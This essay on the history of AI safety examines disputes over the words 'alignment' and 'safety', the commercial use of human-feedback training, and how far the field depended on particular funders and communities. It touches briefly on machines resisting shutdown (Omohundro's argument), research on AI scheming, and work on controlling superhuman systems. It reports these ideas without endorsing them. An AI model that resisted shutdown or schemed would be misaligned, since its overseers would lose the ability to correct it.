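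People who used the word "alignment" soon disagreed about what it meant. Paul Christiano, who had previously called his subject "AI control", considers a system aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Yudkowsky uses "alignment" for everything needed to get good outcomes from very advanced AI, a definition Christiano thinks is terrible. Neither could make the other give up the word. Calling this disagreement a clash of forces teaches a historian nothing more about it.

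The dispute with AI ethics researchers was more like a struggle, because the two sides wanted some of the same things. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination by hiring software, and ask who is accountable for them. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026) summarises each side's main complaint. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into instructions for engineers. The first complaint makes sense only if money and attention are limited, which helps explain why ethics researchers attacked the safety agenda instead of ignoring it.

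They also fought over the word "safety", since it was entering laws and the names of summits. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares two American documents. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety. The Californian bill SB 1047 was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could pass either standard and fail the other. The governor of California vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its definition of safety did not become law there.

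When the British government held its first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a post on the blog Crooked Timber objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people who had already been denied state benefits or asylum because of AI errors. The post also said the summit was looking hundreds of years ahead, which is unfair, since many people who fear extinction expect the danger within decades or sooner. During the summit Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes: "is that not existential for her?" This is a clear example of what Foucault calls turning a vocabulary against those who used it before, because Harris applied "existential", the summit's most serious word, to the kind of harm that the summit had put second.

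Wang thinks "safety" also works as a boundary object, a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for concerns ranging from civil rights to biological weapons. This fits badly with Foucault's picture, because several groups used the word at once and all had a reason to leave it vague. The broad meaning prevailed in official documents for a while, but according to Krueger, "AI safety" has gone back to being shorthand for concern about extinction in conversation, so neither meaning prevailed everywhere.

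Roytburg and Miller measured the split between safety and ethics researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same camp. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could reach each other in five steps through shared co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent, so the gap is real but not very wide.

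They overstate some of their other results. They report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, and call the connection fragile. But the figure is 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects a few people publishing with many others. Removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates the paths through this small group, but it does so in the shuffled networks too. More than half of the authors with two or more papers count as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both lists. Keywords are a crude measure, but the result does not suggest two isolated camps.

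A study of co-authorship also can't show a struggle. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but they aren't in conflict. The data start in 2020, when ethics researchers already had their own conference, so the study can't show how the split came about. The evidence for conflict has to come from what people did, as when Harris took up the word "existential". The network study adds an estimate of how far apart the two groups were while they argued.

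### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that this model rates highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, published the best-known early version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). With less than an hour of one person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. They offered the method partly as an answer to the worry that machines would pursue goals that did not match ours, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that he wanted to make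 the first powerful systems as safe as possible, and the method was a practical attempt to do so.

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains that it had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. It could translate "apple" into French if someone gave it a list of fruits with their French names and left the last translation blank, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction. Alignment techniques, most famously training on human feedback, turned it into a product that anyone could use without such tricks. Krueger says that problems other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight.

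The procedure stayed much the same, but its main purpose changed from research on controlling future machines to making a chatbot helpful enough to sell. Nietzsche's rule applies both to guesses about the method's origin and to guesses about its present effects. Someone who knows only today's chatbots might wrongly assume that a company invented the method to please customers. Someone who knows its history might assume that a chatbot trained this way must be safe because the method came from safety research. The second mistake is more dangerous because the model has learned to produce what people approve of, and people can approve of a wrong answer.

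The meaning of "alignment" changed along with the method. Krueger says many researchers came to use it for getting large language models, like GPT-3, "to do what we want". The people who introduced the word had been asking how to make a system *want* to do what we want. A model might follow instructions for years and still be untrustworthy in a situation its training never covered. Krueger thinks developers have no convincing way to check, and that when they call a model aligned, they mean it seems aligned to them. He thinks the various loose uses of the word all make the situation look better than it is.

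OpenAI's need for a usable product explains most of the change. It needed a model that followed instructions, and would have needed one even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. Christiano argued in 2023 that cruder methods would have done nearly as well commercially. The evidence that business seized the method from safety researchers is poor, because the researchers who developed it worked for the companies that sold it, and many of them were glad to see it used.

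There was a real fight inside OpenAI, but it was over resources and priorities. Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team was studying how to control systems much more capable than people, and he complained that it had struggled to get enough computing power. The parties and stakes are clear, and a historian can learn a good deal about OpenAI in 2024 from the dispute, but it can't explain why human feedback had become a commercial technique two years earlier.

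### New names in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That month the new American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

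Krueger traces the trouble partly to the earlier success of the broad meaning. Racial and gender bias were among the main targets of early safety work on language models. This made it easier for the Trump administration and people in the technology industry to treat AI safety as a form of "wokeness", and to dismiss worries about unemployment or extinction along with it. If he is right, broadening the word around 2015 made it more respectable among researchers and easier to attack in politics. Nobody in 2015 planned this, which fits what Foucault says about responsibility.

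The check has different results for the two countries. American officials were openly hostile to the word "safety", and it is hard to imagine the Commerce Department dropping it otherwise. The British case is less clear. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, but "security" also described much of what the institute did, such as testing whether models could help with cyberattacks. A historian would need the government's internal papers to judge how much each reason mattered. The British government also took a side in the older quarrel over meaning, since its announcement ruled out work on bias, one of the main concerns of AI ethics, and kept the institute focused on the most serious dangers.

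In September 2026 the words used in the dispute changed. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. A well-known open letter of 2023 had called for a "pause". Unlike a company that pauses, one that promises to "pace" itself can keep going, which may be why two competitors could both accept the word. President Trump said the United States was not going to put on the brakes.

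He had already signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters and other non-statutory documents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. His science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition. The same day, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord cannot be enforced. It asks each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up problems. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The president then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation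 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a mind that greatly surpasses people in almost every field, and most of his book is about how such a mind might destroy us. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Less than a year later the American government was using the word for AI in general, including the ordinary kind, so officials may now take a call to prohibit superintelligence as a call to prohibit even things like spam filters.

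The president's change of word made his critics' position harder to state, which fits the idea of a vocabulary turned against its users. But there is no good evidence that he chose the word to weaken them, and he may simply have thought it sounded better. Until somebody finds a draft or a memo that mentions them, it is safer to claim only the effect. The accord doesn't look much like a battle either. The companies accepted the government's word, the government left the companies to supervise themselves, and each seems to have got what it wanted.

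The new meaning has not yet prevailed. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), from the American government's international broadcaster, still has to explain in November that super intelligence is what people commonly call artificial intelligence, and it goes back to "AI" several times. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* covers the same agreement and uses "AI" throughout, apart from one reference to "what Trump calls" super intelligence. The word "safety" is also still in use, despite its removal from the institutes' names. According to VOA, the American treasury secretary said that his government and China's would use a November summit to work out how to warn each other of SI safety problems. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and will continue to unless Congress adopts a definition of the new term.

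## Testing what depended on particular funders and communities

People sometimes say that AI safety exists because a few rich donors paid for it. They may mean that nobody would have thought of the danger without the donors, or only that fewer people would have heard of it. The fourth step of the procedure, testing the contingency, has to begin by settling which claim they mean, because evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

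### Hacking's distinction

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2000) asked a similar question about science in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* If the results of an investigation are correct, would any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject have reached them too? Inevitabilists think it would, and contingentists think it might not.

Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, describes both camps. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, thinks physics could have developed without quarks and been just as successful. The physicist Sheldon Glashow thinks intelligent aliens would arrive at much the same laws as ours. Hacking takes a middle position. He thinks history and culture decide which questions are "live", meaning that they make sense to scientists at the time. Once scientists have answered a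 live question satisfactorily, the answer is in some sense inevitable, but nothing guaranteed that anyone would ask the question.

Hacking's position suits part of AI safety well. The difficulty that Nate Soares and his colleagues found with shutdown buttons follows from the mathematics, and any competent person who posed the problem would probably have run into it. But very few people had posed it, and with different institutions people might have posed it much later. Hacking's question fits forecasts less well, because it is about correct results, and nobody yet knows whether an estimate such as a ten per cent chance that AI will kill everyone is correct.

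Martin thinks people should say which part of science could have been different and what it depended on, rather than rate science as more or less contingent. He discusses an example from the philosopher Howard Sankey. Geologists came to accept continental drift in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Navy was paying for research on the ocean floor to help its submarines. Without the submarines, they would probably have accepted it later, but the continents would still have drifted. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, points out that inevitabilists can accept that methods and applications might have been different, and object only to the same claim about results.

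Historical accident may have affected whether anyone thought of an idea such as the danger from AI, what form it took, who came to hold it, and how prominent it became. Bostrom owed the word "potential" in his definition of existential risk to transhumanism, which in this case affected the idea's form. Someone with no interest in becoming posthuman could have defined the risk only as human extinction.

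### Running the test

Nobody can rerun history, so a historian must argue about what would have happened. Kinzel's *State of the field* shows how this goes wrong for both camps. Critics tell contingentists to "put up or shut up" by producing the equally successful alternative science they say was possible. Contingentists can fairly reply that this would take whole communities of scientists working under different conditions, but our own history offers little evidence about a world that different.

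Inevitabilists have the opposite problem. In the seventeenth century the astronomer Ole Römer calculated the speed of light at about 140,000 miles per second; the true figure is about 186,000. An inevitabilist can say that Römer would have got it right with our instruments and no mistakes, but this amounts to saying that people who do what we did will find what we found. A counterfactual is most useful when it changes one thing and keeps the rest. A historian of AI safety can usefully imagine that one donor had given his money to a hospital instead, but not that the computer industry had never existed.

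The best evidence that an idea was inevitable is that people reached it independently. The historian of science Gregory Radick proposed this test, and Kinzel uses Radick's example to show how easily it misleads. In 1900 three botanists, De Vries, Correns and Tschermak, seemed to rediscover Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity independently, but they shared influences and had all come across Mendel's work earlier. Their conclusions also only partly resembled his.

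The same two checks apply to AI. Wang takes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning to show that existential risk is inherent in how people conceptualise AI, which is an inevitabilist claim. Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote about machines that might escape human control, but Good had been Turing's assistant, so the three reached that worry independently at most twice. Their ideas also differed, and none of them argued, as Omohundro did, that a harmless goal like playing chess gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. The early writers are therefore good evidence that somebody would have had the general worry, but much weaker evidence that it would have taken the form it has in Bostrom's book.

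The test has four parts:

1. Say what is supposed to have been contingent: that anyone thought of the idea, its form, who held it, or its prominence.
2. Name the accident, and ask what would probably have happened if that alone had been different. A donor who says no may leave room for another who says yes.
3. Look for independent routes. Check that the people had no common source and that they reached the same idea, not just a similar conclusion.
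4. Put dates on the money and on the interest. A grant can't have caused a belief that the recipient already held, though it may have kept the recipient working on it.

Effective altruists already reason like this about their own donations. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are working on her problem, a grant to her achieves little, because one of them would have found her results anyway.

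Money can also create a belief by persuading people who would otherwise have thought something else, select people who already hold it by giving them jobs and a community, or amplify it by paying for books, conferences and lobbying that carry it to a wider public. Amplification creates beliefs among the audience too, but the audience hears an argument and can reject it more easily than someone whose salary depends on the belief.

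### James Martin's gift

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, supposedly began with a lucky dinner. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) repeats a story that the institute's staff used to tell. In it, the university sat Bostrom next to James Martin, who had made his fortune in computing, and Bostrom talked about existential risk and transhumanism until Martin was "blown away".

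Bostrom no longer remembers the order of the dinners and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so he can't give his own account. According to Ough, Bostrom had already appeared in a documentary that Martin produced. Julian Savulescu, who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest gift until then. A small part of it started the institute and was enough to fund a few people for three years.

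The gift did not lead Bostrom to the idea of existential risk, since he presented his paper on it in 2001, before the gift. Campos and Schiff date the institute to 2003, which would put it before the gift as well. But when the institute closed in April 2024, it said in its final statement that it had existed for 19 years, which fits a founding date of 2005. A two-year error in the founding date could therefore change whether the money appears to have come first.

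The gift had little to do with AI at first. The institute's early research was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly funded by the European Union, and Bostrom and his colleagues focused more on AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved. But Martin's money may have affected the form the idea took. Bostrom's staff did not have to teach and came under less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic way, which must have made it easier for a chapter on AI to grow into *Superintelligence*. Someone with a full teaching load might have written a shorter book or none at all.

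The institute also brought together people who already thought along similar lines. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, had been an Extropian like Bostrom. But Toby Ord came from the movement against global poverty. He may have changed his mind through working with Bostrom, and his letters and drafts from those years could be checked for evidence of this.

Martin's gift probably made the most difference to the idea's prominence, because an Oxford institute gave the subject a standing that a website could not. Without it, Bostrom would still have been a young philosopher with unusual publications, and Yudkowsky's institute would still have existed in America. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman all praised *Superintelligence*, and Musk became a donor. But Martin's grant covered three of the Oxford institute's nineteen years, and other people must have thought the work worth supporting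 after that. The subject would probably have become respectable without him, but later.

### The funding record

The main donor to AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The idea clearly came before the money. Holden Karnofsky explained in 2012 why his charity evaluator did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, and he later ran Open Philanthropy and built up its AI programme from about 2016. He had encountered other people's arguments about AI safety before he funded more of them.

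The most detailed public record of the money is a dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026. It contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million. Readers can compare some of its figures with what funders have published. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the foundation's recent commitments. The Effective Altruism Forum has an entry, *Future Fund*, on the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up in February 2022.

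| | The LessWrong dataset | Funder's page or forum entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor, 2024 | About $28 million, for technical safety | $168 million, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Main donor, 2025 | No total | $351 million |
| FTX fund, announced | About $160 million | At least $100 million in 2022, and perhaps $1 billion |
| FTX fund, paid | $18.7 million to AI safety | Around $100 million to all causes |

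The two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of six, partly because the smaller one leaves out fieldbuilding (paying for courses, fellowships and the like), which is a large category. Non-public grants may explain another part of the gap, since the compiler of the *ai safety funder bulletin* works from public grants and does not know what the others add up to. For earlier years the sources agree fairly well. The dataset gives the main donor's total as about $305 million up to 2024, and Campos and Schiff give $330 million up to 2023. The recent figures in particular need care as a measure of how much the field depended on one donor. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

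The dataset's compiler makes an unfair comparison in treating the FTX fund as a warning about the gap between promises and payments. The promise covered everything the fund meant to support, while the $18.7 million covers only the AI safety grants that the compiler could identify. The staff of the FTX Future Fund described their purpose as improving humanity's long-term prospects, which included subjects other than AI. By the forum's account, the fund paid out roughly the minimum it had planned. It fell far short only of the $1 billion it had mentioned as a possibility.

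The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a useful test because it removed a large donor for reasons unrelated to AI. If interest in AI safety had depended on that money, it should have fallen, but the dataset's count of safety preprints, which includes each paper once, rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, so nobody can tell how far the field would have shrunk without it. The collapse does show that the field could lose one of its biggest donors and keep growing when something else was drawing people in.

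Governments began funding the field in 2023. The dataset lists $159 million for Britain's AI institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, followed by Canada, the United States, Australia and the European Union. Coefficient Giving's own figures contradict the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government entries total about $340 million, some of it budgeted over four or five years, while the foundation committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone. Adding the British institute's running costs, about £50 million a year, would narrow the gap for those two years but not for 2026.

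Governments are not a wholly independent route either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, is head of safety at the American government's centre for AI standards. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI, though the article is critical of the community.

The dataset's compiler also compares each topic's funding with the attention it receives, measured by papers. The gap is clearest for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset records only about $1 million in grants for it. To estimate how many papers a topic's grants would produce, the compiler multiplies them by the number of papers per dollar across the whole field. Interpretability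 has about 37 times as many papers as this estimate.

The factor depends on a very small number, and one overlooked grant of $9 million would reduce it to about four, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that donors did not create the interest. AI companies also pay interpretability researchers directly, and investors put $50 million into a single start-up, Goodfire. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the surge of interest on the leaders of Anthropic and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. He may be partly right even though the recorded grants for interpretability are small, because the dataset's largest category, $326 million, is fieldbuilding, and a trainee on a fellowship can choose interpretability without any donor having made a grant for it. In a 2024 paper, the academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more positive explanation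 of the subject's appeal, which included free pizza.

Funding outpaced papers in other areas. Grants for governance, meaning research on laws and policies for AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. In cases like this, funders may have turned a question into an active area of research. But governance researchers often write reports and brief officials, so counting papers is a poor measure of their work, and the gap may be due more to the measure than to the funding.

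The compiler acknowledges that the number of events recorded for a year reflects how hard somebody looked, and that 2024 and 2025 were searched in far more detail than the early years. The fall in foundations and strategy from 67 per cent of events before 2014 to 6 per cent after 2023 is therefore uncertain, especially as the early period contains only nine events. Keyword counts can also mislead, since a phrase may become common years after people started working on the subject. The compiler treats explanations of why things happened as interpretations open to dispute. The most reliable entries for testing contingency are dated grants with an amount and a recipient.

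Even when a grant is well documented, it can be unclear what would have happened without it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe the resulting argument within the field. Critics say that the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so made AI more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some influence over its approach to safety. The defenders are probably right about the fundraising, since OpenAI's wealthy backers had announced $1 billion of support in 2015. It is harder to judge whether the influence was worth anything, because that would require evidence of a decision that OpenAI made differently because of the grant.

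### Ahmed and colleagues on the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who worked together at Princeton, studied how the AI safety community keeps itself going. They call it an epistemic community, a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. In their view, its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping communities into one. A notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that members now work throughout industry, academia and policy, which keeps their ideas in circulation.

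They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the field. The student joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in order to reduce AI risk and ends up at a company building language models. The story involves both selection and persuasion. The student was already looking for like-minded people, but might have joined a group concerned with biased hiring software instead if that group had met on a different evening. So the community can determine which danger a concerned person takes up, though it may not create the concern about technology.

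The four practices probably work in different ways. Career advice moves people who are already persuaded into particular jobs. Forecasts put numbers on a worry, and officials and journalists find numbers easy to repeat. A prize can bring in outsiders, though the organisers set the question and the judges decide which answers are good. Forums select people as well as persuade them. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, and applicants must earn its members' trust, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer it was much easier to take somebody he already knew.

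Ahmed and colleagues describe this well, but they set out to study one community in depth and mostly left out parallel ones. Without a comparison, they can't show that people would have believed something else if the forums had not existed. Medicine also has journals, career advice, prizes and social ties between doctors. Better evidence could come from MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, where applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers could compare the applicants MATS barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If the two groups had similar views before the course but different ones two years later, the programme would have changed people's views. If the groups still agreed, MATS would mainly have selected people who already held those views.

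The closeness of the community also makes it harder to identify independent routes to the same result. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry that most papers on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, come from a small set of overlapping authors. If the same people wrote or advised on five such papers, all five could be correct, but a historian should count them as one route until somebody outside the group gets the same result.

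One of the community's largest effects may have been on the building of AI. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to his institute, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. The founders might well have found another investor, since they were gifted and venture capital was plentiful. Still, Foucault wanted historians to record accidents like this one, in which Yudkowsky helped to start a company of the kind he had been warning about for years. More recently Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the community, closed one of its main programmes because its leaders doubted that it had done more good than harm, given how much it might have helped to speed up AI.

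### Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, publicly took up the worry. In March Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in the most advanced AI work, and in May Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. If they reached their views independently of the communities, they are a strong second route to the worry, but if the communities persuaded them, they are an example of the communities' success.

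Hinton and Bengio had both known the arguments for years. According to a *New Yorker* report in November 2015, Hinton met Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that year and said that he did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he did the research at all, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Bengio's institute in Montreal received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 for work on AI safety, and David Krueger, who belonged to the community worried about extinction, took his doctorate there. If exposure to the arguments or money had been enough, Hinton and Bengio should have changed their minds well before 2023.

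Language models had changed in the meantime, and both Hinton and Bengio said that recent systems had made them expect human-level AI much sooner. This explains the date better than any grant does, since their contact with the communities is not known to have changed that spring. It also fits Hacking's middle position. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had kept working on a question that most researchers thought silly, so a developed argument was already available when the evidence changed.

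Hinton and Bengio are therefore only partly independent witnesses. They judged the technology's progress for themselves, and few people were better able to. But the account of why a very capable machine might be dangerous had been circulating around them for a decade, and they could have absorbed it without noticing. A historian would need their lectures and letters from before 2023 to see whether they had worked out any of the reasoning on their own.

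The communities had a clearer effect on what happened next. The letter Bengio signed came from an institute that Musk had supported with $10 million in 2015. In May 2023 both men signed a second statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. These organisations had the staff and contacts to make private alarm front-page news within weeks. When Bengio started his own safety organisation, LawZero, in 2025, Open Philanthropy was among its donors, so here too the larger sums came after he had formed his belief.

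### What the money did

The evidence for amplification is good. The gift to Oxford, the open letters and the growth of policy research all gave existing arguments a bigger audience. Critics of the field agree. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that ideas about superintelligence receive "outsized resources". Their best example is a fellowship programme through which Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

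Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the adviser arrived, so the fellowship did not create his interest in AI, though it may have affected which risks he heard about and how often. Comparing drafts of his speeches and bills from before and after 2022 would help show whether it did.

Selection is also well supported, because many of the people donors paid already held their views. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg did, as did many later applicants who wrote on the forums before anyone employed them. Selection can still skew a field's thinking. If donors support fifty people who think AI may kill everyone and two who doubt it, the published arguments will lean towards the first view, even if nobody has changed their mind for money.

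There is little evidence that money created the belief. Where the dates are clear, the interest came first. The evidence for that order is weakest for people who entered the field after about 2020, when courses, fellowships and salaries were already available. Many of them may have come across the arguments because a donor had paid for a student group. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and its AI commitments for 2026 alone should exceed that. Evidence about a few dozen mostly unpaid people on a mailing list can't settle how money on that scale affects what a twenty-year-old comes to believe.

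## Stating where the historian stands

Historians of AI safety have employers, donors and opinions too, and in the fifth step of the procedure they say where they stand. This step draws on sections 5 to 7 of Foucault's essay, where he describes the kind of history he wants, mocks existing historians, and ends by doubting that anyone has a right to the truth.

### Effective history

In section 5, Foucault contrasts effective history with history written from outside time, as if the historian already knew how everything turned out. From that viewpoint, each past event looks like a stage on the way to a known result. He calls the viewpoint "apocalyptic objectivity" because only someone at the end of the world could occupy it.

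Foucault's "effective" historians assume no constants, even in feelings, instincts or bodies. People find it consoling to recognise themselves in the past, but Foucault thinks this recognition misleads them. He goes too far when he says that nothing in human beings, not even the body, is stable enough to help us understand other people. Cicero once wrote to a friend that the vegetables at a dinner party had upset his stomach for days, and modern readers easily understand him. Historians only need to check each supposed constant before relying on it.

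Effective historians also treat events as singular. Turning an event into an example of a trend makes it look inevitable. Foucault complains that we want historians to tell us the present rests on "profound intentions and immutable necessities", when it came out of haphazard conflicts. A chart of interest in AI safety rises through November 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The curve shows neither event, and a historian has to ask separately what each did.

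Foucault thinks traditional historians look up at noble periods and lofty ideas like frogs at the foot of a mountain. He wants them to look at what is nearest, such as food, digestion and the nervous system, and then step back, as a doctor looks closely to make a diagnosis. In the history of an intellectual field, the nearest things include rent, visas, shared houses and forum moderators' rules.

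Finally, Foucault wants effective historians to admit where and when they are writing and which side they prefer, and to approve and disapprove openly. Historians have good reason to state their sympathies, because readers who know them can allow for them. But historians still need evidence for their claims.

### The historian's descent

In 1824 the German historian Leopold von Ranke wrote that he did not want to judge the past, only to show how it actually was. Foucault considers this sort of restraint bad taste. He says historians who refuse to choose between great and disgusting things secretly enjoy belittling the great ones. He calls the historian the demagogue's double, because historians hide their malice behind objectivity as demagogues hide theirs behind talk of universal truths, and he traces the historian's ancestry back to Socrates.

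Foucault's most useful remark here is that historians who silence their own will go on to discover a higher will at work in the past, such as Providence or a final purpose. This is plausible, because a story gets its direction partly from the historian's choices about where to begin and what to leave out. If the historian conceals those choices, the direction seems to belong to the events. An unstated standpoint is therefore one way teleology gets into a history whose author does not believe in it.

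Foucault's account of the historian's ancestry is less convincing. He says that history comes from the common people and flatters them, but Thucydides was an Athenian general with a stake in gold mines. By the argument of section 2, a humble birth would not discredit historians anyway. Foucault also praises genealogists in section 5 for suspecting that something shameful lies behind lofty periods, then blames historians in section 6 for belittling lofty things. He distinguishes the two by saying that genealogists look down from above and historians look up from below, but this difference of attitude would be hard to detect in their writing.

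### Three uses of history

In section 7, Foucault turns to Nietzsche's 1874 essay *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (translated by Ian Johnston, revised edition, 2010). Nietzsche asks how much history people need to live. He writes that cattle are content because they remember nothing. People cannot live that way, but they must forget a good deal to act. He describes three kinds of history that serve life, and a danger in each.

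Monumental history is for people who want to do something great and cannot find examples around them. They reason that if greatness was possible once, it is possible again. Somebody who hopes to renew German culture may be encouraged by the thought that a hundred men brought about the Renaissance. But to make the past a model, a monumental historian has to smooth over its particulars and play down its causes, until it is hard to distinguish from myth. People who dislike new work also praise dead heroes in order to disparage the living.

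Foucault turns this veneration into parody. Historians gave the French Revolution Roman costumes and Wagner's age the sword of a German hero. The genealogist joins in, but hands out so many costumes, from Caesar to Jesus to Zarathustra, that none can be taken seriously. A parodist could do the same for AI safety's founders by placing Samuel Butler, who called for the destruction of every machine, next to I. J. Good, who wanted an ultraintelligent machine built as soon as possible.

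Antiquarian history is for people who want to preserve the place they came from. They read the town walls, the council's decrees and the local festivals as a diary of their own youth. Nietzsche thinks this can make people happy in poor and harsh surroundings. But they risk valuing everything old equally and treating anything new as an enemy. They may end up collecting for its own sake, down to trivial details from other people's biographies.

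Foucault uses the same patient attention to break up an identity. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that history makes one happy to possess "not an immortal soul but many mortal ones". LessWrong, with its archive and much-quoted early posts, suits antiquarians well. A genealogist could use the archive to show members that their interest in human reasoning came partly from a search for programmers, that their concern for future people came through other channels, and that nobody planned for one community to hold all these beliefs.

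Critical history is for people whom the past oppresses and who need to break with it. They put the past on trial and condemn it. Nietzsche says the judge is life itself, which is always unjust, though a just judge would usually reach the same verdict. This is dangerous because people descend from the mistakes they condemn. At best they acquire a new habit, a second nature, which may overcome the first.

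Instead of this trial, Foucault has the judges examine their own will to know until they can no longer think of themselves as neutral seekers of truth. He calls this the sacrifice of the subject of knowledge. He says Nietzsche faulted critical history for sacrificing life to truth. But Nietzsche's passage on critical history describes life as the judge. His complaint that truth is destroying life comes in the next section, where he objects to the demand that history become a science. Foucault's third pair therefore matches less neatly than the other two.

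### Questions for a historian of AI safety

Foucault does not say how to examine a historian's standpoint in practice. Three questions cover most of what he asks for:

- Who pays the historian?
- What would the historian like to be true?
- Would the historian treat the opposing side in the same way?

The last question resembles a rule the sociologist David Bloor proposed in 1976, that historians should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. The easiest way to apply it is to swap the names in a history and see whether it still sounds fair.

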